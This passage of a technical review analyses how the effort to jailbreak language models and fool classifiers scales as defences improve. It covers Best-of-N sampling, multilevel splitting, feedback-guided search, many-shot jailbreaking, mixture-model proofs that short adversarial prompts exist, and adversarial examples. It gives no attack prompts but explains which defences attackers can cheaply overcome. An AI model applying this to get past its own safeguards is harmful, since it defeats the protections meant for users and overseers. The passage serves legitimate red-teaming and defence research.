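In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned the Beta calculation into a forecasting method called SABER. They made 100 attempts at each of the 159 HarmBench requests, estimated α from the successes, and predicted ASR after 1,000 attempts. The predictions were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points across twelve combinations of attack, target model and judge.

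A simpler alternative to SABER takes each request's observed success rate as its true p and applies 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Its average error was 12.04 percentage points, because it assigns zero probability of success to any request that fails 100 times. A request with a p of 1% has a 37% chance of failing all 100 attempts, but will almost certainly succeed at least once in the next 900. When Feng and colleagues attacked GPT-4.1-mini with random text changes, the simpler method predicted a success rate of 77% and SABER predicted 89%, while the actual rate was 93%.

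The version of SABER that worked best starts from the result after n attempts and extends it to N:

Unbroken share at N = unbroken share at n × (n/N)ᵅ

The formula can also be rearranged to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given ASR. Suppose 20% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and the attacker wants to reduce that to 5%. This takes 1,600 attempts per request if α is 0.5, and 25,600 if α is 0.25. Feng and colleagues' formula therefore implies that a small α slows the attacker, which contradicts their comment at one point that a small α makes risk grow rapidly.

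In one case, repetition reversed the ranking of two attacks. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack from a specially trained model succeeded more often than random text changes on the first attempt, but the random changes were ahead by the fifteenth. A defender who tests only single attempts could prepare for the wrong attack.

### Does the power law give way to something faster?

A forecast from 100 attempts to 1,000 covers only one tenfold step. Over longer runs, researchers disagree about the shape of the curve.

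Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, studied attacks that add specially generated text to each request and then sample many responses. Without the added text, the unbroken share fell as a power law. With it, the share for weaker models such as Llama-3.2-3B fell much faster, and eventually exponentially. For a stronger OpenAI model, the decline stayed close to a power law even with the added text. The paper's abstract links short added texts to power-law growth and long ones to exponential growth, and reports similar behaviour in models from 3 billion to 70 billion parameters.

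Their explanation can be put in one formula:

Unbroken share ≈ C × N⁻ᵇ × rᴺ

Here r is the chance that the model responds safely to the hardest request on a single attempt. If some requests have a chance of a safe response arbitrarily close to 1, r is 1 and only the power law remains. If the added text gives even the hardest request a 1% chance of success, r is 0.99, and by 500 attempts the last factor alone is below 1%. On this account, a strong enough attack removes the tail of nearly unbreakable requests that had slowed the attacker down.

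Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both the power law and the reason for the exponential part. He borrows a model from the physics of glass, in which particles escape from traps of different depths. Each request has a barrier that the language model must cross before it gives a harmful answer, each random variation adds another barrier of random height, and p falls exponentially with the total height. Barrier heights across requests roughly follow a bell curve, which leaves fewer requests with an extremely small p than a Beta distribution would, so the exponent should keep rising with more attempts instead of settling at a fixed b. In his experiments, it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 after a few hundred.

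Biroli attributes the exponential part to the list's finite length. Any finite list has a hardest request, and once the attacker has broken nearly everything else, the unbroken share follows that request's exponential curve. In the three-request example, the unbroken share falls from 42% to 12% between 100 and 1,000 attempts, but by 10,000 it is down to 0.0015%, because even the hardest request has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being broken on each attempt.

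To check this, Biroli drew random subsets of different sizes from his 400 requests. The exponential part began later in larger subsets, as expected if the length of the list is the cause. When fitted to at most 100 variations per request, his model predicted the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 variations to within a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 to 1.9 for the Beta method.

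These results also have weaknesses. Biroli used open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and, in most experiments, added noise inside the model instead of changing the text. He also relied on automated judges. When people checked a sample of the responses that his main judge had flagged for one model, they agreed that only 14% were harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. This affects the point in dispute because the estimated start of the exponential part depends heavily on the judge. For one of his models, it was about 100 attempts with the main judge and about 20,000 with the stricter one.

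The subset test is good evidence about the attacks that Biroli ran, but he did not run those of Halder and colleagues, whose added text came from methods that improve an attack step by step. He says his model does not describe such methods. The two explanations are also partly compatible. Text that makes every request easier would let the hardest request on a finite list succeed after fewer attempts, so the exponential part would appear earlier even if the text set no lower limit on p. Repeating the subset test with the added text would help to decide between the explanations. If the exponential part again starts later on longer lists, the length of the list causes it. If it starts at the same point whatever the length of the list, the added text has given every request some minimum chance of success.

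### Which requests did the defender fix?

The logarithmic claim is wrong for blind repetition, however these disagreements are resolved. The chance that all N attempts at a request fail is close to e⁻ᵖᴺ, which depends only on the product pN. If a defender cuts every p tenfold, an attacker who makes ten times as many attempts gets the same ASR. This is true for any spread of difficulty, including a Beta distribution and Biroli's bell curve.

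On a graph of ASR, however, a uniform tenfold cut can look disappointing. In Hughes and colleagues' formula, it leaves b unchanged and multiplies a by 10ᵇ, which is only about 1.9 when b is 0.28. For an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts per request against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate would fall from 78% to about 62%. Getting back to 78% would take 100,000 attempts per request. Because the curve is so flat, a much better defence lowers ASR only modestly, but the attacker also needs many more attempts to make up the difference.

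Real improvements are rarely uniform, and when they aren't, the average p can be a very poor guide to the attacker's effort. The table below shows how many attempts an attacker needs at each of the three earlier requests to restore an ASR of 88%.

| What the defender changes | Average p | Attempts for 88% ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.7% | 1,000 |
| Cuts every p tenfold | 0.37% | 10,000 |
| Cuts only the easiest request, from 10% to 0.1% | 0.40% | 1,700 |
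| Cuts only the hardest request, from 0.1% to 0.01% | 3.67% | 10,000 |

Fixing only the easiest request reduces the average p about ninefold, almost as much as the uniform cut does, yet the attacker needs only 1.7 times as many attempts. Fixing only the hardest one barely changes the average but multiplies the attempts needed by ten. Biroli similarly concludes that, for the same typical difficulty, a model whose requests vary more in difficulty is weaker against a few attempts but more resistant to a great many, because some requests remain very hard to jailbreak.

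The attacker's work hardly increased because the defender had not made the hard requests any harder, and those already accounted for most of the attempts. Getting an answer to the easy request now takes a hundred times as many attempts, exactly as the 1/p rule predicts. A researcher who saw only the first and third rows might mistake this for Kirchner's pattern, in which the success probability falls sharply but the attacker's work increases little.

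## When does feedback make a tenfold cut cost only a constant amount?

An attacker who can tell a near miss from a wide miss can start the next attempt from the near miss instead of repeating blindly. Under the right conditions, this is enough to make effort grow logarithmically, so that each tenfold cut in success probability adds only a constant amount of effort.

The argument is easiest to follow with odds. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), the chance that an attempt works divided by the chance that it fails. Suppose feedback lets the attacker keep improving the way they draw attempts, and each improvement multiplies the odds by the same factor r. When p is small, the starting odds are almost equal to p, so after k steps they are about p × rᵏ. They reach 1, which is an even chance, when

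k = log(1/p) / log r

If each step doubles the odds, an attacker who starts at one in a million needs 20 steps, and one who starts at one in a billion needs 30. More generally, if each step multiplies the odds by r, each tenfold cut in p adds 1/log₁₀ r steps, or about 3.3 when r is 2, however small p already is. If every step takes the same effort, this is Kirchner's law, and his constant c is the effort of one step divided by log₁₀ r.

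That constant can be large. If each step raises the odds by only 1%, a tenfold cut adds about 231 steps. The formula holds only if r stays the same when the defence improves. If a better defence also lowers r, effort grows faster than the logarithm.

Real progress is less regular. In one successful attack that Ziegler and colleagues logged against their injury filter, a contractor's edits cut the classifier's odds of an injury about fivefold in the first eight minutes, fivefold again in the next seven, and 35-fold in the last eight. This is a single attack, and the classifier's score is not the contractor's chance of success, but the edits did divide the odds repeatedly, as the formula requires.

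### Multilevel splitting

Engineers use a method that works this way to estimate how often a structure or machine will fail when failures are too rare to observe. It is called multilevel splitting or subset simulation (Cérou and Guyader, 2014, *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*).

The method needs a score for how close each input comes to failure. A researcher draws 1,000 random inputs and keeps the 100 with the highest scores. The lowest score among those 100 becomes the first threshold. The researcher then copies these 100 inputs and makes small random changes to the copies, rejecting any change that takes a copy below the threshold, until there are 1,000 inputs again. A further rule keeps inputs that were common in the original distribution common in the new set. The 100 highest-scoring inputs in the new set give a second, higher threshold, and the process repeats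 until the threshold reaches the score that counts as failure.

About one random input in ten exceeds the first threshold, and about one in ten of those exceeds the second. The probability of failure is the product of these fractions, so it is one in a million with six thresholds and one in a billion with nine.

| p | Blind sampling, mean samples for one success | Splitting, samples | Splitting, with 1,000 changes per new sample |
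|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | about 2 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 million | 6,000 | about 5 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 billion | 9,000 | about 8 million |

Someone who wants only one success can stop earlier. If p is one in a million, the fourth set of 1,000 inputs already has a good chance of containing a success, so the search takes about 4,000 samples. If p is one in a billion, it takes about 7,000. A tenfold cut in p still adds 1,000 samples.

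The last column accounts for system runs that the sample count leaves out. A copy with one small change is nearly the same as the original, so researchers may make many changes in a row, running the system after each one, before they count the result as a new sample. At 1,000 changes per sample, splitting takes more runs than blind sampling when p is one in a million, but over a hundred times fewer when p is one in a billion. The number of runs still grows logarithmically as p falls, but splitting saves runs only when success is very rare.

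Errors also build up from level to level. With 1,000 independent samples, the estimate of each one-in-ten fraction is typically off by 9.5%. The errors combine to about 23% over the six levels needed to reach one in a million, and to about 28% over the nine needed to reach one in a billion. To estimate the smaller probability as accurately as the larger one, the researcher needs 1,500 samples per level instead of 1,000, which raises the total from 9,000 to 13,500.

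For a fixed accuracy, the number of draws therefore grows as the square of log(1/p), as Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014) proved in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*. Their formula gives about 20,000 draws for a 10% error when p is one in a million, and 45,000 when p is one in a billion. Blind sampling would take 100 million and 100 billion draws. They assume that every new sample is drawn independently from the inputs above the threshold, and they call this assumption "a severe limitation, from a practical viewpoint". The squared logarithm matters less to an attacker, who wants a success and doesn't need an accurate estimate of p.

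### Splitting on neural networks

In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) used splitting to measure how often a network fails on random inputs. One test used a small network that judged whether two cars were going to collide, and 500 properties it was supposed to satisfy. Exact checking methods had shown that 172 of these could fail. At each level of splitting, they kept the best tenth of 10,000 samples and made 1,000 changes per sample. They found a failure for all 172 properties, typically in about three seconds each. Blind sampling took about three minutes and ten billion samples per property, and still missed eight of the rarest failures.

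Researchers followed an image classifier's failure probability down to a cut-off of e⁻²⁵⁰, less than one in 10¹⁰⁸. That takes about 109 levels, each cutting the probability tenfold. Blind sampling would need more than 10¹⁰⁸ samples on average to find one failure that rare.

Splitting also works on current language models when the failure has a natural scale. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) looked for random prompts that make a model produce an extremely long response. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds rose from 878 tokens (word fragments) to 1,719, 8,118, and finally the target of 20,000, which about one prompt in 3,000 reached. Each level took 900 new runs, so events near one in a hundred took 1,900 runs, those near one in a thousand took 2,800, and those near one in ten thousand took 3,700.

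The researchers fixed the 900 runs per level in advance, so these totals don't directly confirm the logarithmic law. They found that response length kept climbing with that number of runs. Blind sampling would have turned up one such prompt after about 3,000 tries, fewer than the 3,700 that splitting used, although splitting ended with hundreds of them. Eshra and colleagues checked four of their estimates for open models against blind sampling and make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events. They also tested for overlong answers rather than jailbreaks, and because every answer has a length, the score is available from the first prompt.

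### A score that rises before success

A lock with 20 on–off switches that opens for exactly one setting illustrates how much the score matters. In one version, a wrong guess reveals nothing, while in the other, the lock displays how many switches are in the right position.

| Switches | p for a random guess | Average guesses if the lock reveals nothing | Most guesses needed if it shows the number right |
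|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 1 in a million | 524,000 | 21 |
| 30 | about 1 in a billion | 537 million | 31 |

With the display, a thief flips one switch at a time and keeps each change that raises the number. Adding ten switches cuts the chance of a lucky guess by a factor of about a thousand but adds only ten guesses to the thief's work, or about 3.3 for each tenfold cut. Without the display, the same ten switches multiply the work by about a thousand.

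A password check rejects a guess with seven of eight characters right in the same way as a guess with none right. Computer scientists call this kind of search the Needle problem. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018) shows that when only one of S possibilities works and the others all look alike, the best strategy needs (S + 1)/2 guesses on average. The number of guesses therefore still grows in proportion to 1/p, though never repeating a guess cuts it by about half. Designers of cryptographic systems aim to make partly correct guesses indistinguishable from entirely wrong ones.

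The lock with the display is a standard problem called OneMax. According to *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021), most classic evolutionary algorithms, which make random changes and keep the improvements, need at least about n log n guesses for n switches, while the best possible strategy needs only about n/log n. Here log₂(1/p) equals n, so the first number grows slightly faster than log(1/p) and the second slightly slower. *Reducing the Arity in Unbiased Black-Box Complexity* (2012) cites a proof that about n/log n guesses are also enough when each position can hold any of a fixed set of symbols. A password system that reported the number of correct characters would therefore provide almost no protection, even for long passwords.

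Jailbreaks fall somewhere between the two locks, depending on what the attacker can see. Redwood's contractors saw an exact score, but an attacker who sees only refusals needs a substitute, which is hard to build. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) explains why, using the example of an AI agent that might delete important data. The agent either deletes the data or doesn't, so the outcomes can't guide a search until it has found a case of deletion.

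The ideal score would be the chance of ending in failure, given what the model has written so far. Computing it exactly means adding up every possible continuation, and even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has about 10⁴⁷ possible continuations of ten tokens. Before the model has written anything, this score is p, the number the researcher set out to find. Training another model to predict the score doesn't avoid the problem, because the training data would contain only one failure in every 1/p attempts. Yang and colleagues instead score something the failure requires, such as issuing a delete command. Their early experiments suggest that this substitute can be good enough even if it only loosely matches the ideal score, though errors grow as the match gets worse.

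Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) write in *SCARCE* that jailbreaks have no natural score of this kind. They built one from the internal state of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, by measuring how close each conversation came to known jailbreaks. Their estimates of the jailbreak rate were off by 2.6% on average, as long as at least one user in a thousand was an attacker. But the type of score that had worked best on images of handwritten digits did worse on jailbreaks, so they had to choose another. Their approach also needs labelled jailbreaks to begin with, so it can only measure how common a known kind of failure is.

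### Small changes and connected paths

Splitting works only if slightly changed copies of a good input are often good too, so even a perfect score doesn't help if small changes to the input make it vary unpredictably. If a quarter of the copies stay above the threshold, each new sample takes about four tries at every level. If a small change scrambles the score completely, a copy is no more likely to pass than a fresh random input. Only about one copy in a hundred thousand would then pass at the sixth level, and the number of tries would again grow in inverse proportion to the success probability.

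Webb and colleagues controlled this by halving the size of their changes whenever fewer than about 23% of them passed. That works for images because a pixel's brightness can change by any amount. Text edits can't keep shrinking, because the smallest possible edit replaces or removes a character, and even a small edit can have a large effect, since a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

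A searcher who keeps only improvements also needs a route from an ordinary input to a successful one that doesn't first pass through worse scores. Without one, the searcher gets stuck. Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, warned engineers that subset simulation depends on easily overlooked assumptions about the shape of the failure region, and called for ways to check them. *Niching Subset Simulation* (2022) gives an example in which the search climbs towards a minor failure region and never explores the one where most failures lie. The run ends normally but severely underestimates p. This mistake is worse for an engineer than for an attacker, who can use a failure from either region, but getting stuck before reaching any failure is a problem for both.

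Dead ends do seem to occur in language. Yang and colleagues tested a rival method that makes local changes to a model's output and tracks a score. It found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000, which they attributed to successes being isolated from one another. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, saw similar failures in earlier methods that search for input text that makes very small models produce a particular rare word. For the rarest words, those methods often found no text that worked.

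Both teams got around the gaps by working inside the model. Parulekar and Liu ran splitting on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, which can change by tiny amounts. Yang and colleagues adjusted the model's weights and estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. An attacker who can only send text to a company's server can do neither, and a set of activations that produces the forbidden output may not match any text. These results therefore show that gradual progress toward the forbidden output can be possible inside a model even when gaps prevent it in text.

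### A defence that stays fixed

All of these calculations assume that the system does not change during the search. Webb and colleagues explicitly treat the network as fixed and known. But a company that runs a chatbot can retrain it, add a classifier or block an account partway through an attack.

The effect of changing the defence depends on how much of the attacker's progress survives. Suppose an attacker doubles the odds of success at every step, and the defender makes a change after every 25 steps that wipes out all progress. An attack that starts at one in a million reaches an even chance in 20 steps, before the change. One that starts at one in a billion would need 30. Those three tenfold cuts in p keep the attacker from ever reaching an even chance, although each would have added only three or four steps against a fixed defence. If the attacker's best inputs still score well after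 the change, the search continues almost as before.

### Finding an attack and using it again

The logarithmic law describes the effort needed to find a first success. A second success usually takes far less effort, because the search can start near the first. At the end of a splitting run for a one-in-a-million event, about 100 of the last 1,000 samples are successes. Blind sampling would need about 100 million attempts to collect 100 successes.

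Ziegler and colleagues did something similar with text. For each snippet that contractors had written to fool the classifier, GPT-3 generated paraphrases until five to ten of them also fooled it. When people checked the training data, they found an injury in only 21% of the paraphrases, compared with 46% of the contractors' own snippets. Paraphrasing still added about 2,600 confirmed failures to the contractors' 690 or so, with no further searching by the contractors.

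If finding an attack costs c × log₁₀(1/p) and each use costs u, then m uses cost

c × log₁₀(1/p) + m × u

As m grows, the effort per use approaches u, which does not depend on p. Anyone who copies a published attack needs only u. A lower p therefore makes the first discovery harder, but it does not hinder people who already have the method until the defender changes the system so the method stops working.

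### Fewer random failures, same path

The two locks also show why p is a poor guide to effort. Adding ten switches to the lock with the display makes a random guess about a thousand times less likely to succeed but hardly slows the thief. Removing the display from the 30-switch lock multiplies the thief's work by about 17 million without changing p. This is because p depends only on the fraction of settings that open the lock, not on whether the thief can use one guess to make a better one.

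A stricter threshold makes a classifier reject more inputs, so random failures become rarer, but it doesn't change the score each input gets. Edits that lowered the score before still lower it, and the attacker only has to lower it a little further. In the single attack that Ziegler and colleagues logged, tightening the threshold from 5% to 0.2% would have added less than eight minutes. By contrast, their adversarial training doubled the time contractors took to find a failure, without measurably changing the rate of random failures.

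A defence can also improve p for one set of inputs and worsen it for another. Webb and colleagues followed an image classifier as it was trained to withstand small changes to its inputs. It became more robust to changes twice as large as those used in training, but after about 20 rounds it started to become less robust to changes three times as large as those used in training.

An attack can exist even when p is zero. Webb and colleagues point out that the inputs that break a network may lie in a region that random sampling has no chance of hitting. The formula for k would then give an infinite number of steps, but an attacker who starts somewhere else, or who can work out the direction of the nearest failure, might find one quickly. They write that against a capable adversary, the distance to the closest failure may matter more than how common failures are.

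## What do theorems about prompt length and distance to an error prove?

Two theoretical results about neural networks describe how big an attack has to be, in sentences or in changes to pixels, but not how many attempts it takes to find one. They therefore support Kirchner's claim less than they appear to. The first result, about language models, is that as a bad behaviour becomes rarer, the length of the prompt needed to bring it out grows only with the logarithm of that rarity. The second, about image classifiers, is that as random mistakes become rarer, the distance to the nearest mistake grows even more slowly than a logarithm.

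### A mixture of two text generators

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) introduces a framework called Behavior Expectation Bounds, which treats a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved and a badly behaved text generator. The bad generator has weight α, the chance that the model's text comes from it before anyone enters a prompt.

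A prompt changes that weight by Bayes' rule. If the bad component is ten times as likely as the good one to produce the prompt, the odds in favour of the bad component rise tenfold. A prompt full of hostile sentences therefore makes further hostile sentences more likely.

Suppose each sentence of the prompt adds β, on average, to the natural logarithm of those odds. When α is small, the log-odds start at about −log(1/α). After n sentences they are −log(1/α) + βn, and they reach zero, which is an even chance, when

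n = log(1/α) / β

This has the same form as the earlier formula for guided search, with each sentence multiplying the odds by e^β. But the steps here are sentences in a finished attack, whereas the steps in guided search are stages in looking for one.

The exact theorem has two more terms. Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and assume that the bad component's average score stays at or below some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. They prove that there is a prompt of length

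(1/β) × [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. A smaller ε means that the model must behave more nearly like its bad component. The table uses ε = 0.1.

| α | Sentences for an even chance, β = 1 | Same, β = 5 | Sentences in the theorem, β = 1 | Same, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 1.4 | 10.6 | 2.1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 2.8 | 17.5 | 3.5 |

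Each tenfold cut in α adds 2.3/β sentences, and the extra terms do not depend on α.

The proof assumes that the two components stay distinguishable. In a prompt sampled from the bad component, each new sentence must favour that component by more than β on average, however long the prompt already is. A prompt of n sentences then favours the bad component by more than βn on average. At least one prompt must match or exceed that average, so a suitable prompt exists.

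The required attack length also grows logarithmically with the number of answers a developer generates to choose from. Suppose the developer generates 100 answers to every prompt and shows only the best-behaved one. The attacker then needs all 100 to be bad, which adds log(100)/β to the length, or 4.6 sentences when β is 1. Safety instructions placed before the user's prompt are a stronger defence, because the required length grows in proportion to the length of the instructions. With the values that Wolf and colleagues estimated for one model, ten sentences of instructions add at least fifteen sentences to the attack.

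### Three sentences against Llama 2

Nobody knows how to extract a bad component from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues built a substitute by fine-tuning a copy of the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on statements showing a bad behaviour. They sampled ten prompts from the copy and fed them to the original model one sentence at a time. After each sentence, they drew 32 responses and classified them by hand.

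They used the rate at which the original model's predictions approached the copy's to estimate that log(1/α)/β was about 3. As predicted, the original began to misbehave after roughly three sentences, and a default safety instruction delayed this by about one sentence. Their estimates of log(1/α) for LLaMA models ranged from 18 to 30, which puts α between about one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. If those estimates are right, even such a small α gave very little protection against the right kind of prompt.

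However, the two behaviours, being disagreeable and opposing immigration, were mild, and the researchers judged each response by its first sentence alone. Getting a hostile opening sentence out of a model is much easier than getting pages of accurate, dangerous instructions.

### Is the mixture real?

The theorem requires a model's output distribution to split into a good part and a bad part, and the bad part must stay bad and distinguishable from the good part after every possible prompt. That is much more than a split into a better and a worse part, which any probability distribution allows. Wolf and colleagues argue that a model trained on text from many sources inherits a mixture of those sources. They also found that a simple classifier could use a LLaMA model's internal state to tell good statements from bad ones, with an average accuracy of about 95% over 100 behaviours. This is good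 evidence that the model represents the difference, but weaker evidence that its output is a sum of two separate generators.

One of their experiments suggests that the mixture assumption can fail. When they formatted the bad sentences differently, the chat model kept behaving well. They used this result to estimate β, treating the chat model as the good component, and got about 20. At that value, each bad sentence should multiply the odds of the bad component by almost half a billion. If the fine-tuned copy had been a component of the chat model with any appreciable weight, the chat model would have started behaving badly almost immediately. The copy must have had practically zero weight, or it was not a component at all.

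Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tested the mixture idea in a setting where they knew it was true. They trained small models on equal amounts of text from five artificial generators, then measured how the models' predictions improved as a prompt supplied more examples from one generator. A formula based on Bayes' rule recovered roughly equal weights for the generators. It also predicted the rest of each curve better than three rival formulas when fitted to the first 5%. However, all four formulas fit the whole curves about equally well, so a good fit on a commercial model would not prove that the model is a mixture.

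If α is exactly zero, log(1/α) is infinite and the theorem does not apply. Language models give every word some probability, so no sentence is impossible before any filtering. But a tiny probability for each bad sentence does not mean the model has a bad component that takes over once the prompt favours it. Some services sample only from the most likely words, which can make the chance of a bad answer to a plain request exactly zero. This does not protect against the theorem's prompts, which make bad sentences likely.

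**A limit on prompt length** should also help in principle, because the proof's guarantee does not apply if the required prompt does not fit. In practice the limit would have to be very tight. With β = 1, a limit of 100 sentences removes the guarantee only if α is below about one in 10⁴³. Wolf and colleagues show that if later sentences help less than earlier ones, so that β shrinks slowly as the prompt grows, a working prompt still exists but must be longer. If β falls as one over the square root of the length, the required length grows as the square of log(1/α), and the table's 6.9 and 13.8 sentences become 48 and 191. A limit of 100 sentences would then remove the guarantee once α fell below about one in 22,000. Even without the guarantee, a shorter prompt that the proof does not cover might work.

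Some evidence for such diminishing returns comes from many-shot jailbreaking, in which the attacker fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced, on Llama 3.1 8B, Anil and colleagues' earlier finding that the negative logarithm of the harmful response's probability falls as a power law in the number of examples. Such a curve flattens as examples accumulate, so a constant β may overstate the attacker's progress.

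**Safety training might change β as well as α.** In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, β was about five times larger for the chat model than for the same model before safety training. They suggest that training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt. Suppose training cuts α from one in a thousand to one in a billion. If β stays at 1.5, the attacker needs 13.8 sentences instead of 4.6. If β rises fivefold, the attacker needs only 2.8, so training would make the model easier to attack.

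When Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after safety training, they found instead that training had lowered the prior weight of harmful behaviour without changing how readily examples in the prompt brought it back. The two teams used different models and measurements. Wolf and colleagues also used different text formats for the chat model and the untrained one, so their fivefold difference may partly reflect the format, and they present the rise in β as a conjecture. The logarithmic formula requires a defence that changes α but not β, which is closer to what Arora and colleagues found. But even in their small models, heavier fine-tuning changed the predictions within each component as well as the weights.

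### Noise and the nearest error

The result about images starts with a picture that a classifier labels correctly. Adding independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value produces noisy copies of the picture. Let p be the share of these copies that the classifier gets wrong.

If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, only movement straight towards it matters. The noise in that one direction is also normally distributed with standard deviation σ. An error occurs when it exceeds d, the distance from the original picture to the boundary, so

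d = σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − p)

where Φ⁻¹(1 − p) is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability p.

| p | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33σ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72σ |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.75σ |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000,000 | 7.03σ |

The first hundredfold cut in p adds 1.39σ to the distance, and the next adds only 1.03σ. For very small p, the distance grows roughly as the square root of log(1/p).

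*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) used this relation to explain why tiny changes to a picture can fool a classifier that copes fairly well with heavy noise. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour images, consists of 3,072 numbers, so noise with σ = 0.1 typically moves it 5.54 units. If 1% of such noisy copies cause errors and the boundary is flat, the nearest error is 0.23 units from the original, about 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy.

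Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula held. For each test picture, they found the noise level that caused errors 1% of the time. They then searched for the nearest error by following the network's gradients, which show how each pixel affects the output. For several networks, on CIFAR-10 and on the larger ImageNet pictures, most results were close to the formula's predictions. The network that deviated most had adversarial training, and its errors were farther away than the formula predicted.

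Individual pictures can differ a lot from the average. The model labeled 0.1% of noisy copies of one panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula gave a distance of 0.246 to the nearest such error, and a search found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

A second result holds for a boundary of any shape. Ford and colleagues apply a classical theorem about the normal distribution to show that at least half of the noisy copies lie within σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − p) of an error. A flat boundary is the best case for the defender. Pictures less than 5 units apart look almost identical, and at σ = 0.6, keeping errors more than 5 units away requires an error rate below one in 10¹⁵. The theorem is about distances from the noisy copies, so it does not guarantee an error near the clean picture.

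The error rate under random noise also does not always track the distance to the nearest error. Adversarial training made a network for reading handwritten digits more resistant to small malicious changes, but under one kind of noise its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network, so it made about seven times as many errors.

The p in the formula is the error rate under noise around one picture, which differs from the error rate on ordinary pictures. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, found that ordinary errors tended to lie near the true boundary between categories, where people also struggle to judge pictures. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere, and many were obvious mistakes. Restricting the attacker to realistic pictures removed 90% of them, and training with noise had a similar effect. A classifier's score on ordinary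 pictures can therefore be a poor guide to how close its nearest error is.

### Short is not the same as easy to find

Given their assumptions, these theorems prove that an attack exists and that it is short or close to the original input. They don't prove that the attack takes little effort to find, though people often read them that way. That depends on what the attacker can see, as it does for the two locks described earlier.

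Suppose α is one in a thousand, and one in 50 ordinary sentences adds 1 to the log-odds of the bad component while the rest do not help. Seven helpful sentences in a row then give the attacker an even chance. If α is one in a million, the attacker needs fourteen.

| α | Prompt length | Average tries, guessing whole prompts | Average tries, one sentence at a time with a visible score |
|---|---|---|---|
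| 1 in 1,000 | 7 sentences | 780 billion | 350 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 14 sentences | 6 × 10²³ | 700 |

Doubling the length of the prompt doubles the work for an attacker who can see the log-odds after each sentence, but squares the number of tries for one who must guess the whole prompt.

Whatever the numbers, a blind attacker who draws prompts at random from well-behaved text needs at least about 1/α of them, on average, to find one that gives an even chance. The bad component must be about 1/α times as likely as the good component to produce such a prompt. The good component can therefore produce these prompts at most about a fraction α of the time, since otherwise the bad component's probabilities for them would add up to more than 1. Wolf and colleagues' assumptions thus imply that prompt length grows logarithmically, while the number of blind attempts grows at least as fast as the inverse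 law.

The search would be easy for someone who could sample from the bad component. Wolf and colleagues prove that most prompts drawn from it work once they are long enough. For one set of values they measured on Llama 2, five sentences would be enough for 90% of prompts to work. They acknowledge that attackers have no access to this component, and they used a fine-tuned copy of the target as a substitute. Anyone who can make such a copy already has a model that misbehaves without a clever prompt. An attacker might instead fine-tune a different model and try its prompts on a closed one, but the theorem does not predict whether they would work.

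For images, the gap between how near an error is and how easy it is to find is even wider. In the CIFAR-10 example, the nearest error is 0.23 units away. An attacker who takes random steps of 0.5 units, more than twice that distance, will hit an error less than once in 10¹⁵⁰ steps, because almost every direction in a space of 3,072 dimensions runs nearly parallel to the boundary. An attacker with the network's gradients can move almost straight toward the nearest error. Ford and colleagues used 200 gradient steps per noisy picture in one of their tests.

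Some defences have worked only by disrupting that search. Ford and colleagues re-examined several that make the gradients vanish, so that the usual attack finds nothing. Under random noise, these classifiers did no better than undefended ones. The errors were still there, and other researchers later found them with better methods, so a failed search doesn't prove that a classifier is safe. Finding the exact distance to the nearest error is also NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. An error that is proven to be close may still be hard to find.

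### A bound that assumes the search succeeds

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, prove a different kind of result, titled "Jailbreak is unavoidable". They divide a prompt into a concept, such as a dangerous topic, and a query, the wording around it. The attacker may change only the query. For each concept, the model assigns probabilities to n possible answers, some harmful and some safe. Su and colleagues count the model as jailbroken if the harmful answers have a total probability of at least p, a small threshold.

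They assume that the attacker can find queries that shift the model's probabilities towards harmful answers by up to a distance ε. The chance that a jailbreaking prompt is available is then at least

1 − γₛ × [1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1))]

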